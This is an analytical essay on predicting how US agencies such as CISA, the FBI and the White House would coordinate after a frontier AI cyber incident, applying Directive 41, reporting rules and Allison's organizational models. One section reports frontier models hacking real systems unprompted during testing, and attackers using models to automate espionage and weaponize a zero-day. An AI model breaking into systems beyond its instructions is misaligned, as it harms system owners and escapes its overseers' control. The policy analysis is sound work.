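# Predicting how government agencies would behave in a frontier AI cyber incident

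## What is being predicted, and the agencies that would respond

In the United States, several agencies share the response to a major cyberattack. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) pursues the attackers, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps the victims, the intelligence agencies try to identify who was behind it, and regulators collect reports from the companies they oversee. The White House is responsible for coordinating them. A 2016 presidential directive and a national response plan describe how this should work.

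Agencies do not always respond to a crisis as planned. Each has its own procedures, legal powers and rivals, which shape what it does in the first days. The political scientist Graham Allison offered two models for explaining government decisions. The organizational process model treats them as the output of organizations following standard procedures, and the bureaucratic politics model treats them as the result of bargaining among officials. Both models can also be used to predict decisions. Responses are hard to predict when an attack relies on a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, because the agencies wrote most of their procedures before such models existed.

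### Three kinds of frontier AI cyber incident

The White House's *United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), or Directive 41, defines a cyber incident as, roughly, an event on or through a computer network that harms, or is about to harm, the security of computers or the information on them. A frontier AI cyber incident is one in which a frontier model did a substantial part of the work. Which agencies would have a role depends heavily on who, if anyone, directed the model.

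Most often an attacker uses the model as a tool. At a House hearing in December 2025, Logan Graham, who heads the Frontier Red Team at the AI developer Anthropic, said a state-sponsored group had automated 80 to 90 percent of a spying campaign and used people only for the critical decisions, MeriTalk reported. In June 2026 a witness told the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) that Google's threat intelligence group had found criminals using a model to help discover and weaponize a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The criminals planned to exploit it on a mass scale, but Google and the maker fixed it first.

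Deciding what counts as "a substantial part" takes some judgment. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the audit office of Congress, lists a low-skilled attacker who in February 2026 used several commercial AI services to get into devices that had weak passwords and no second login check. That attack relied largely on stolen credentials, so a forecaster could reasonably leave it out. The report also describes a clearer trend, in which AI agents carry out several stages of an attack with little human input. Software built for this purpose is called an agentic offensive framework.

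A model can also break into real systems without instructions to do so. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that frontier models carried out autonomous hacks during testing in 2026 and that House Democrats now plan to investigate the companies. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four such cases, in which testers had told the models that they were in a simulation but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Investigators of such a break-in would be dealing with a known company and its lawyers rather than trying to identify a foreign hacker.

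Another type of incident is the discovery emergency, in which a model finds a weakness so serious that the finding is itself a crisis, before anyone has broken into anything. Directive 41 covers this because its definition of a cyber incident may include a vulnerability that someone could exploit. The possibility is no longer remote. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on recent advances in cryptography that they had restricted access to weaknesses their models had found. They had already told the US government, and they saw no immediate threat to the public. The House Homeland Security Committee's hearing *Not If, But When*, set for December 10, will cover frontier AI, encryption risks and readiness for a major incident.

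### What a forecast is about

A forecast of agency behavior assumes the incident has happened and predicts what particular agencies do next. The things worth predicting are mostly mundane: which agency hears first and from whom, how long it waits before telling the others, who speaks to the press, whether the White House sets up a joint group, whether CISA orders government offices to disconnect a product, and whether Treasury announces sanctions. *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus* (Hodgson, Horton and Malone, 2025), a RAND study of government decisions about AI-enabled attacks, sorts the options into private-sector engagement, diplomacy, law enforcement, finance, commerce, the military and intelligence. These categories can serve as a checklist of areas where the government might act.

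Each prediction needs to name an agency, an act and a date so that it can be proven wrong. An example is "CISA and the FBI will publish a joint advisory within ten days of the first press report", which anyone can check online. A prediction that "the agencies will struggle to coordinate" is too vague to test.

### Three ways a response goes wrong

A coordination failure occurs when agencies with compatible aims act late, duplicate work or hinder each other because information or tasks did not reach the right agency. One sign is that an agency learns of the incident from the press when another agency already knew. Another is that two agencies ask the same victim for the same server logs in the same week.

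A turf conflict is a dispute between agencies over who has authority, budget or credit for a task. Outsiders can see one through competing claims, as when two agencies each announce that they lead the response, or through an official's departure. *National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross leaving the government* (Geller, 2026) reported on November 19, 2026 that Cairncross, once a close ally of the president, was leaving and had lost favor after clashing with other officials over AI security. Within a week, the White House's *President Trump Unleashes Whole-of-Government Effort to Protect America’s Critical Infrastructure* (2026) presented the administration's cyber work as coordinated across the whole government. Official statements are poor evidence of whether agencies are in conflict.

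In a procedure mismatch, staff correctly follow a standard procedure that does not fit the incident. A standard procedure is a rule or rehearsed routine for responding to a familiar trigger. The sign of a mismatch is that staff meet a deadline or complete a form, but the result helps nobody. CISA's new incident form is a possible example. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that victims state on the form whether malicious software, deception of staff, hacking or an insider played a part. A victim could answer all of that truthfully and CISA might still not learn that the intruder was a model acting without orders.

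Any of these can produce the same visible event. Suppose CISA hears of an intrusion four days after the FBI did. The delay is a coordination failure if the FBI's message went to a mailbox nobody was reading, a turf conflict if supervisors held the message back to keep control of the case, and a procedure mismatch if they correctly applied a secrecy rule meant for ordinary criminal cases. Outsiders can rarely tell which at the time, so it is safer to predict the four-day gap and settle the cause later from hearings and inspectors' reports.

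### The agencies

CISA, part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), defends civilian government networks and offers help to everyone else. It can order civilian agencies to patch or disconnect a system, but private companies may decline its help. It is uncertain how much help it could give at once. *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies* (Geller, 2026) reported in September that the agency was close to filling posts it had been working without. *CISA outlines internal plan to swiftly address cyber, infrastructure threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that in November the agency's leadership sent staff guidance on what senior officials need to know about major risks and the agency's own ability to respond. The FBI, part of the Department of Justice, investigates. It can obtain warrants, seize servers and build criminal cases.

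The National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks. US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, defends the Pentagon's networks and can attack an adversary's computers abroad. Neither leads the response to a civilian incident, though either may be the first to learn of one. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the intelligence agencies and combines their intelligence. Its Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center does this for cyber matters.

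Inside the White House, the National Security Council (NSC) staff runs the committees in which departments settle policy, up to the Principals Committee of cabinet secretaries. The National Cyber Director, a post Congress created in 2021, advises the president on cyber strategy and coordinates policy across agencies but does not command them. In late November 2026 the intelligence chief, Jay Clayton, also became acting National Cyber Director, while the White House hoped the Senate would confirm Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, to the permanent post (Geller 2026, *US intelligence chief gets additional role as acting national cyber director*). For now, one person represents both the intelligence agencies and the White House office meant to coordinate them with other agencies.

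The Treasury can impose sanctions on attackers and trace ransom payments. It is also responsible for banks, which makes it one of what the government now calls sector risk management agencies. The White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) assigns energy to the Department of Energy, hospitals to Health and Human Services, water to the Environmental Protection Agency, and defense contractors to the Pentagon. DHS has ten sectors, alone or shared, including information technology. AI has no sector of its own on that list, and a frontier developer would most naturally fall under information technology.

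The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce, writes security standards that civilian agencies must follow. It also houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models. CAISI may well understand a misbehaving model better than any other federal office, but it has no power to investigate crimes or order a network offline. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security, recommended making CAISI the lead agency for AI risks and involving AI companies in writing CISA's response playbooks. A June 2026 executive order has since added some AI roles to the older arrangement.

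### The official plan, step by step

Directive 41 was meant to answer a question that Lisa Monaco, then President Obama's homeland security adviser, heard too often after attacks, "who do I call for help?" She recalled the question when she introduced the directive, MeriTalk reported at the time.

The response begins when the first federal agency to become aware of an incident notifies the other relevant agencies, which the directive requires it to do "rapidly". The White House did not set a deadline in hours, which matters for scoring predictions about this step.

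Agencies then pursue several lines of effort at once. Threat response means investigating the attack, attributing it and finding ways to disrupt the attacker. The Justice Department leads it through the FBI and a joint task force. Asset response means helping victims protect and repair their systems and finding others with the same weakness. DHS leads it, now through CISA, which did not exist in 2016. ODNI leads intelligence support. The last line of effort is the victim's own work of keeping its operations running, notifying customers and answering the press. A federal agency under attack does this for itself, and the government typically stays out of this work when the victim is a private company.

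These leads do not apply to every network. Under the annex, the Secretary of Defense manages both threat and asset response on the Pentagon's network, and the Director of National Intelligence does the same on intelligence networks. A forecast that puts CISA and the FBI in charge would be wrong if the victim were a military base.

Officials also grade the incident on a six-level scale, the Cyber Incident Severity Schema. The plain-language meanings below follow Matthews's *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*, and the consequences come from CISA's draft *National Cyber Incident Response Plan Update* (2024).

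| Level | Color | Meaning | What follows under the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | White | Unconfirmed or insignificant | Ordinary handling |
| 1 | Green | Wider consequences unlikely | Ordinary handling |
| 2 | Yellow | Wider consequences possible | The plan starts to apply; agencies may use parts of it |
| 3 | Orange | Measurable impact expected, for instance on national security, public safety or the economy | A "significant cyber incident"; agencies typically use the whole plan |
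| 4 | Red | Severe, with significant consequences expected | As for level 3 |
| 5 | Black | Imminent threat to essential infrastructure, government stability or lives | As for level 3 |

The step from level 2 to level 3 matters most because that is where an incident becomes significant under Directive 41, meaning it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. An incident on a federal network that meets the separate legal test for a "major incident" qualifies automatically. Intrusions are fairly easy to grade this way because officials can look at the damage. A discovery emergency is much harder to grade because a flaw that only its finder knows about has done no harm yet, so two careful officials could put the same flaw at level 1 and level 4.

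The directive provides two coordinating bodies for significant incidents. One is the Cyber Response Group, which works on policy at the White House and includes senior officials from State, Treasury, Defense, Justice, Commerce, Energy, DHS, the CIA and the NSA, among others. The choice of its chair could cause friction. The annex gave the role to the president's Cybersecurity Coordinator "or an equivalent successor", but the White House abolished that post in 2018. CISA's draft lists the group's lead only as the Executive Office of the President. Both the NSC staff and the National Cyber Director work in that office, so on paper each has an argument for the chair.

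The Cyber Unified Coordination Group is a temporary body that handles operations for one significant incident or a set of related ones. The Principals Committee, the Deputies Committee below it, or the Cyber Response Group can order its creation, and two agencies that regularly sit on the Cyber Response Group can request it. The directive also requires one whenever a significant incident affects a company on a DHS list of infrastructure owners whose failure could have catastrophic regional or national effects. Outside that list, no incident automatically triggers a group. CISA's draft says only that a level 3 grade "may" lead to one, so a forecaster should treat the grade and the group's creation as separate events.

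The group normally includes the lead agencies for threat response, asset response and intelligence support, and the agencies for the affected sectors. Companies, states and foreign governments may join if the incident calls for it. The group does not command anyone, and each agency keeps control of its own people and equipment unless the agency heads agree otherwise. When an attack hits several federal agencies, they receive a joint written recommendation on when to restart their systems, but each decides for itself. The group dissolves once the work no longer needs more than one agency. The chair of the Cyber Response Group then orders a review, with a report due in 30 days.

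The National Cyber Incident Response Plan, first published in 2016, adds detail to this structure. CISA released a draft replacement in December 2024, and comments closed on February 14, 2025, according to the agency's page, *The National Cyber Incident Response Plan (NCIRP)*. In late 2026 Matthews was still describing the framework as the 2016 plan plus the draft. The draft carries a warning that it does not represent the government's final position, and CISA wrote it as a flexible framework, expressly not as a step-by-step manual. It is good evidence of who expects to be involved in a response, but weaker evidence of what they will do.

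### Who has to report, and how fast

These responses depend on someone telling the government about the incident. Mascellino noted that, as of November 2026, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. Everyone else may report voluntarily and can have their submissions protected from disclosure.

Congress set out to change this with the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which became law on March 15, 2022. Once CISA's final rule takes effect, covered companies will have 72 hours to report a serious incident after they reasonably believe it happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment after making it. The law gave CISA until March 2024 to propose the rule and another 18 months to finish it, as the law firm Wiley explained in *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). CISA published its proposal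 in April 2024, missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule, and held town halls in June 2026 to hear from industry again. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, took those meetings as a hint of how the agency might change its proposal. Many commenters had asked for a narrower scope, a lighter burden and a better fit with other federal rules.

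The final text of the DHS cyber incident reporting rule went to the White House budget office for review on October 1, 2026. That office has often cleared rules within a few weeks (Wiley, *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*), but this one was still pending on November 10. A separate rule close to completion would give federal contractors who handle sensitive government data 72 hours to report a breach (Starks, 2026, *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data*).

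Other regulators already set their own reporting deadlines. Bank regulators adopted a 36-hour rule in 2021, and in 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission gave public companies four business days to disclose an incident once they judge it material. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*, a consultancy's account of a GAO panel, notes that a utility may have to report one incident to several federal agencies, each with a different deadline and a different definition of a reportable incident. The victim's industry therefore largely determines which agency learns of an incident first. If a bank is attacked, its regulator may well know before CISA does.

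CIRCIA also focuses on victims, but in an unprompted break-in or a discovery emergency, the company that built the model is likely to know first, and it may not be a victim. In that case, what it tells the federal government depends largely on voluntary arrangements, which Egan and colleagues found were already running into difficulty in 2025.

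## Predicting from standard procedures

Standard procedures set reporting deadlines, severity grades and lead agencies. Officials will follow most of these procedures in the first days of an incident, even when they suit it badly. The organizational process model uses this habit for prediction, since anyone who knows the procedures can work out part of the response in advance.

### The rational actor model as a baseline

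People usually explain a government's acts as they would a person's. For example, they might say that the United States chose a naval blockade in 1962, rather than doing nothing or attacking, because it wanted Soviet missiles out of Cuba without starting a nuclear war. Allison called this the rational actor model. It treats the government as a single actor that has goals, compares its options and picks the one with the best expected results. To explain an act, an analyst using the model looks for the goal that the act served best. To predict one, the analyst asks what a sensible government with the same goals would do, and assumes that an option becomes less likely as its drawbacks grow.

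The model is a useful first guess because it needs little information, but an ingenious analyst can find a goal to fit almost any act. Allison and Zelikow (1999), in *Essence of Decision*, give the example of the SS-20, a missile that the Soviet Union aimed at Western Europe from the late 1970s. Western governments thought it was an attempt to change the military balance. Later evidence suggests that the Soviet military was mostly replacing old missiles with new ones to cover a fixed list of targets. Anatoly Dobrynin, then the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled never hearing a Politburo member discuss the political consequences.

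Outsiders can easily make the same mistake in a cyber incident. If CISA publishes a warning four days after a victim called, they may conclude that officials held it back to avoid alerting the intruders. That may be true, but the officials may also have spent the four days getting other agencies to approve the text.

### How the organizational process model works

The model grew out of the study of business and administration. James March and Herbert Simon argued in *Organizations* (1958) that people cannot compare every option, so they search until they find one that is good enough, which Simon called satisficing. Organizations cope with the same limits by keeping ready-made responses and using them when they see a familiar signal. In 1963 Richard Cyert and March applied similar ideas to how firms make decisions.

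Allison applied these ideas to foreign policy. In 1966 he took notes for a group of Harvard professors who met to discuss the gap between what governments intend and what they do. In *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a RAND Corporation paper, Allison (1968) gave three explanations of the American blockade of Cuba, one from each of his models. A journal article followed in 1969 and a book in 1971. Philip Zelikow, a historian who had worked in the White House, co-wrote the second edition in 1999, which renamed the model based on standard procedures "organizational behavior".

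In this model, departments divide a problem according to their existing responsibilities. An attack on a hospital chain becomes a criminal case for the FBI, a repair job for CISA, a patient safety problem for Health and Human Services and perhaps a sanctions case for the Treasury. Each office works on its own part with its own information, and nobody below the White House is responsible for looking at the whole problem.

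Staff and leaders also tend to take the first adequate option. They look for solutions close to the symptom first, and then close to what they are already doing. When an agency faces an unfamiliar kind of breach, it will probably start from how it handled the last breach and change only the parts that obviously fail.

Organizations avoid uncertainty where they can, and seldom try to estimate the odds of different futures. They settle their boundaries with other agencies in advance, and they prepare for a few standard scenarios. The US Army of the 1960s had prepared for large ground battles in which its firepower would be an advantage. When the enemy in Vietnam avoided such battles, the Army found it very hard to adapt.

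The last proposition, that leaders in a crisis can choose only among actions somebody has already prepared, is the most useful for prediction. They can choose one routine over another, use a routine in a new setting, or start several at once. If they order something new, they usually get a slow, partial version. During the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel, and Defense Secretary Dick Cheney insisted on a hunt for the mobile launchers. The American command in the region had no tested way of finding them and thought the hunt was a poor use of aircraft. It complied reluctantly, and Allison and Zelikow call the military results disappointingly modest.

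Allison drew a rule of thumb from this. The best explanation of what an organization does today (*t*) is what it did just before (*t* − 1), and the best prediction of what it will do next (*t* + 1) is what it is doing today. By this rule, the best guide to how the FBI will treat the next breach is how it treated the last one.

Allison and Zelikow write that the rule is more likely to fail when leaders who want change suddenly get a large budget, when money has been short for a long time, or when a failure is so bad that outsiders force the organization to replace people and methods. CISA has been through something like a long shortage of money, so a forecaster should check whether the team that ran a routine last time still exists.

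### The missile sites in Cuba

The Soviet government took great care to hide its missiles on the way to Cuba. According to Allison and Zelikow, the first arrived on September 8, 1962, below the decks of ships with extra-large hatches built for the lumber trade. Yet the crews who built the launch sites did not camouflage them, and an American spy plane photographed them on October 14. The crews started covering the sites only after the Americans had found them.

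The Soviet Union hid the cargo it shipped to Cuba but not the missile sites it built there. This makes little sense as one actor's plan, whether that actor wanted secrecy or wanted the Americans to see the sites. Allison explained this by noting that different organizations did the shipping and the building. The people who ran the shipping had routines for secrecy. The missile forces had never built a base outside the Soviet Union and had not needed to hide their sites at home, so they built in Cuba much as they always had.

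Routine explains a good deal of what the crews did, but later research has shown that it doesn't explain all of it. Soviet participants recalled that a delegation came back from Cuba in the spring of 1962 and assured Khrushchev that palm trees would hide the missiles. The trees were far too sparse. Soviet leaders had thought about concealment but had relied on bad advice.

Allison and Zelikow say in their preface that evidence released since 1971 showed some of the original explanations to be wrong and others insufficient. They now attribute the Soviet build-up to two decisions, one in April 1962 to send conventional weapons and another about six weeks later to send nuclear missiles. The weapons and missiles arrived in the same months, so American analysts saw what looked like a single program. Allison had also argued that the Navy kept its blockade line far out at sea after Kennedy ordered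 it closer to Cuba, but later studies of naval records disputed this. The historian Bernstein argued in his review, *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, that the new edition still failed to explain the crisis.

### The aircraft at Pearl Harbor

On November 27, 1941, ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor, Washington warned its commanders in Hawaii that war with Japan might begin at any moment. The Pearl Harbor commission (1942), the presidential inquiry into the attack, found that the Army there had three prepared levels of alert. The first guarded against sabotage and uprisings on the islands, "with no threat from without". The second added defense against attack from the air and sea. The third sent every unit to its battle position.

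General Walter Short, the Army commander in Hawaii, ordered the first alert level, which guarded against sabotage. His staff grouped the aircraft together, where guards could watch them, and kept them at four hours' notice to fly. On the morning of December 7, Japanese pilots found the planes "ranged neatly wing to wing", in the words of American Heritage's *Pearl Harbor Who Blundered*. By doing what the alert required, Short's men had made the planes an easy target from the air.

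The Navy is an even clearer example of the *t* − 1 rule. Its patrol aircraft normally returned to base on weekends for maintenance, and Allison and Zelikow describe the Navy's activity that Sunday as identical to the day before.

The three alerts explain what Short could order quickly, but not why he ordered the first. The Pearl Harbor commission's findings suggest that the warnings were a large part of the reason, since several stressed sabotage and the Far East. When Short reported that he had prepared against sabotage, nobody in Washington told him that this was not enough. The commission also blamed him and Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, for failing to confer. Kimmel assumed that the Army was running its aircraft warning system in full, and Short assumed that the Navy was flying long-range patrols. Both were wrong, and neither had asked. Someone who knew the Army's procedures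 in late November could have listed three possible alerts and, after reading the warnings, leaned toward the first, but could not have predicted Short's choice from the procedures alone.

### Turning the model into a method

A procedure inventory is a list of what each agency already knows how to do. For each agency, the forecaster writes down its relevant procedures and then four facts about each one:

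- the **trigger**, the event that sets it off;
- the **clock**, how long the agency takes to act;
- the **output**, what comes out at the end, such as a public notice or an order;
- the **owner**, the official who can start, delay or stop it.

The forecaster then compares the first known facts of an incident with the triggers. Where they match, the forecaster predicts that the output will appear within the usual time.

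Forecasters should start with an agency's official procedures, but agencies often depart from these, so it also helps to record what the agency did the last few times. The time each step usually takes is especially useful to know. On September 12, 1962, an American agent in Cuba saw the tail of a large missile. Such reports normally took nine to twelve days to reach Washington. On September 19, the intelligence agencies met and concluded that the Soviet Union would not put offensive missiles in Cuba. Anyone who knew the normal delay could have predicted that the report of the sighting would arrive too late for that meeting.

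The table applies the method to some of the procedures in Directive 41 and to CISA's two main kinds of order.

| Procedure | Trigger | Clock | Output | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling other agencies | A federal agency becomes aware of an incident | "Rapidly", with no number of hours | Messages to the other relevant agencies | Whichever agency learns first |
| CISA's catalog of exploited flaws | A numbered flaw, reliable evidence that intruders are using it, and a clear fix | Often a day or two to list it, then a few weeks for agencies to fix it | A public entry with a due date | CISA |
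| CISA emergency directive | A known or reasonably suspected threat that is substantial for an agency's security | No legal deadline for issuing one | A published order with its own deadlines | CISA's director |
| Cyber Unified Coordination Group | A significant incident at a listed infrastructure company, or a request or order from senior officials | None | A temporary joint group | The White House committees |
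| Review after the incident | The group dissolves | 30 days | A report | The chair of the Cyber Response Group |

Some cells contain no number, and predictions about those steps should allow a wide range of dates.

### A worked example: CISA's directives

CISA can give two kinds of order to federal civilian agencies. A binding operational directive sets a standing rule, such as how quickly to fix flaws or how to secure email. An emergency directive deals with one urgent threat. Congress gave these powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security through changes to the federal information security law in 2014 and 2015, and the Secretary has delegated the emergency power to CISA's director.

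By law, CISA's orders don't cover national security systems or the systems of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. Private companies don't have to follow the orders, but an agency must apply them to any system a contractor runs for it. CISA normally urges everyone else to take the same steps.

The catalog in the table comes from Binding Operational Directive 22-01, which CISA issued in November 2021. Before then, CISA had to write a separate order each time it wanted agencies to fix a particular flaw urgently. Now it adds the flaw to a public list, and agencies are automatically required to fix it. The directive set a default deadline of two weeks for recent flaws and allowed CISA to shorten it in grave cases. By 2024 most new entries allowed three weeks, so a forecast based only on the directive would have been a week too early for those entries.

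An emergency directive depends much more on the director's judgment, because "substantial" has no fixed meaning. Past directives show what CISA has considered enough. The 2021 directive on Microsoft Exchange email servers concerned a flaw that intruders were already using. But in January 2020, CISA issued Emergency Directive 20-02 about a flaw in how Windows checked digital certificates, although it knew of nobody exploiting it. The NSA had found the flaw and told Microsoft, and CISA acted because attackers could study Microsoft's fix and work out how to use the flaw. A discovery emergency could therefore lead to a directive before any break-in, at least once a fix existed.

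The dates of past directives give some idea of the clock.

| Emergency directive | Subject | Public notice of the flaw or breach | Directive | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-02 | Windows certificate checks | January 14, 2020 | January 14, 2020 | 0 |
| 21-02 | Microsoft Exchange | March 2, 2021 | March 3, 2021 | 1 |
| 22-02 | Log4j, a widely used software component | December 10, 2021 | December 17, 2021 | 7 |
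| 24-01 | Ivanti remote-access products | January 10, 2024 | January 19, 2024 | 9 |
| 25-03 | Cisco firewalls | September 25, 2025 | September 25, 2025 | 0 |
| 26-01 | F5 network equipment | October 15, 2025 | October 15, 2025 | 0 |

A rule that says "within ten days of the public notice" fits all six. It would have failed for Emergency Directive 24-02, which concerned a Russian group's theft of Microsoft's corporate email. Microsoft disclosed the intrusion in January 2024, but CISA didn't send the order to the affected agencies until April 2 and published it on April 11. Gaps of zero days can also mislead. F5 had learned of its breach on August 9, 2025, and the Justice Department had allowed it to delay telling the public. The directive came out on the day of the announcement because officials had known for some time. The rule predicts when the public will see an order, but it is a poor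 guide to when the government started work.

A larger problem is that the table includes only cases in which CISA issued a directive. From 2023 to 2025, CISA added roughly 600 flaws to its catalog and issued five emergency directives, none of them in 2023. So CISA usually responds to an exploited flaw with only a catalog entry. The catalog itself may be one reason directives are rare, because CISA can use it to do routinely what once took a special order.

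Suppose, then, that the maker of a popular remote-access product publishes a fix on a Monday and confirms that intruders are already using the flaw. Reporters soon learn that a frontier model found it. The model's part in the attack does not affect CISA's triggers, which concern the flaw and the danger to agencies. The inventory supports these predictions:

- CISA will very probably add the flaw to its catalog by Wednesday.
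- CISA will probably not issue an emergency directive. The chance rises considerably if many civilian agencies use the product at the edge of their networks, or if CISA finds that an intruder has got into one of them.
- If CISA does issue one, it will do so within ten days of the maker's notice. The order will tell agencies to find every copy of the product, check it for intruders, fix or disconnect it within days, and report back.
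- CISA will not order the model's developer to do anything, since it has no procedure or power for that.

The last prediction is the easiest to overlook. The inventory rules out an order to the developer, which a rational actor analysis might well include because the developer could be the party best placed to stop the attack.

CISA has repeatedly issued directives of the kind described in the third prediction, including for SolarWinds in December 2020. In the Ivanti case, it first ordered agencies to apply a temporary protection by January 22, 2024, then on January 31 told them to disconnect the products within about 48 hours. A forecaster should therefore allow for a stricter directive after the first.

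### Objections to the model

Bendor and Hammond (1992), in *Rethinking Allison's Models*, accept that Allison's work deserved its influence but doubt its logic. They argue that many of his hypotheses are only loosely related to his assumptions, and that several of the main claims in the organizational process model are incorrect. For example, they dispute the idea that organizations following simple rules will behave in simple, predictable ways, because simple rules can produce complex behavior, especially when several sets of them interact.

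In 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather, killing 26 people. Allison and Zelikow describe how the Army had not received the right identification codes, the fighter pilots did not know about the helicopters' mission, and the two groups were using different radio frequencies. The inquiry they cite found normal people behaving normally in normal organizations. Hardly anyone could have predicted the shooting from a list of these routines, even though each one was easy to describe.

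Something similar could happen in a cyber response. Suppose CISA lists a flaw only when it has evidence of exploitation that it can act on, while FBI agents keep such evidence to themselves until a judge unseals a warrant. Each habit is easy to predict, but whether a warning reaches hospitals in time would depend on which agency saw the evidence first. The objection is therefore a good reason to forecast each agency's output separately and to be much less confident about the combined result.

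Bendor and Hammond also find it unclear whether Allison's organizations share the same goals. He sometimes writes as though agencies were only trying to coordinate and sometimes as though they were competing. A coordination failure and a turf conflict call for different remedies. Bendor and Hammond suggest studying pure coordination problems separately, because these are difficult even for people who agree completely. Two offices with the same goals that see different parts of an attack through unreliable signals still have to work out who should tell what to whom. An inventory of procedures can help with coordination by showing which messages agencies must send and which are optional, but it helps little with competition.

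In a 1992 article in *International Security*, David Welch judged that the evidence for Allison's models was weak after two decades. Part of the difficulty is that case studies of disasters favor the model based on standard procedures. Historians look for the routine that went wrong, and they rarely write about the times an official noticed that a routine did not fit and changed it.

The missile crisis offers an example of such a change. American nuclear missiles stood in Turkey, and Kennedy feared that officers there might fire them if the Soviet Union attacked. On October 21, 1962, he ordered a special instruction not to fire without his direct approval. The military chiefs objected that standing orders already covered the point, and by the next morning nobody had sent it. Kennedy insisted, and the message went out about an hour later. But nobody at the meeting mentioned the nuclear-armed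 aircraft in Turkey, which remained under standing authorizations that allowed for their possible use. A leader who knows about a routine and pushes hard can change it, often after some delay, but routines that nobody mentions continue unchanged.

Critics have also complained that Allison made routines look like a handicap, when large organizations can't do difficult things without them. The 1999 edition gives this point more weight. One of its examples is the Apollo 13 mission of 1970, when an oxygen tank exploded on the way to the moon. NASA's engineers had no procedure for firing the engine to bring the damaged craft home, but they improvised one in hours because they already had simulators, trained specialists and a plan, tested months before, for using the lunar lander as a lifeboat. When an agency faces something new, it is therefore also worth listing what it could improvise with,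 such as people who have worked together, contracts it can call on and exercises it has run.

### How far to trust the predictions

The inventory assumes only that agencies mostly repeat themselves, so the objections weaken it less than they weaken the model as a theory of government. That assumption is safest when a procedure is written down, has a clear trigger, is controlled by one official and has been used recently by the same staff. CISA's procedure for adding entries to its catalog meets all these conditions. Emergency directives meet fewer, because the director has to decide whether a threat is substantial. Forming a Cyber Unified Coordination Group meets fewer still, because it usually depends on several senior officials.

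It is generally easier to predict what form an agency's output will take than when it will appear, and hardest to predict whether it will appear at all. CISA's emergency directives are much alike, and most came out within ten days of the public notice, but only a tiny share of exploited flaws led to one. A forecaster can therefore be quite sure what a directive would contain while thinking that CISA is unlikely to issue one.

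Sometimes the inventory includes a trigger for which the agency has no procedure. On the evening of November 9, 1989, the East German government made a confusing announcement about new travel rules, and thousands of people went to the Berlin Wall to cross. The border guards had no procedure for such a crowd and had to choose between shooting and stepping aside. They stepped aside. An analyst with a perfect list of the guards' routines could have predicted their confusion, but not which option they would choose. In such cases, it is better to spread the forecast over several outcomes than to assume that the nearest routine will apply.

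Other incidents trigger several conflicting procedures at once. If someone broke into a bank through a flaw that an AI model had found, the FBI could have reason to keep quiet, CISA to warn everybody, and the Treasury to reassure depositors. All three responses would follow the agencies' own rules. Which response comes first may depend on who attends the meeting and how much influence they have.

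## Predicting from each agency's interests and power

When agencies' procedures conflict, someone has to choose between them, or the agencies have to compromise. The bureaucratic politics model covers this part of a response by explaining government decisions as the result of bargaining among officials. A forecaster who uses it studies who holds which job, what they want and whom they can persuade.

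### Where the model came from

Richard Neustadt, a political scientist who had worked in Truman's White House, argued in *Presidential Power* (1960) that a president's orders achieve much less than the public assumes. Agency heads have their own legal duties, staff and allies in Congress, so a president mostly has to persuade them that what he wants is also what their jobs require. Truman predicted that Eisenhower, a former general, would sit in the White House giving orders and find that nothing happened. *Are Bureaucracies Important?* (Krasner, 1972), an essay that otherwise attacks this approach, reports that Kennedy read Neustadt's book with interest and later asked him to study a quarrel with Britain over Skybolt, an American missile.

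Neustadt wrote mainly about presidents. Allison extended the idea to the rest of the government, treating the president as the strongest of many players who bargain with one another.

In *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974; new edition by Halperin, Clapp and Kanter, 2006), Morton Halperin, who had served in the Pentagon and on the NSC staff, described what agencies usually bargain for. He argued that career staff share a view of their agency's central mission, which he called its essence. They fight hard for the money and independence that the mission needs and care less about other tasks. For Air Force officers of the time, the essence was flying combat aircraft, and carrying the Army's troops mattered much less.

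One of Halperin's main cases was the American decision in 1967 to build a missile defense system. The military chiefs wanted a large system against Soviet missiles, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara wanted none, and President Johnson wanted to avoid an open break with either side. McNamara ended up announcing something neither side had originally asked for, a small system aimed at China, in a speech that mostly argued against missile defense.

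### Players, stakes and channels

A player is a person whose job gives them a part in the decision. Most are senior officials and their staffs, but members of Congress and reporters can also become players for a while. The job largely determines which problems a player notices and whom they must keep happy. This is the idea behind the saying "where you stand depends on where you sit," which Allison credited to his Harvard colleague Don Price. In 1949, for example, the Navy and the Air Force fought over money for the B-36 bomber. Predictably, Admiral Radford testified that the plane was a bad gamble, while the Air Force secretary praised its ability to strike distant targets.

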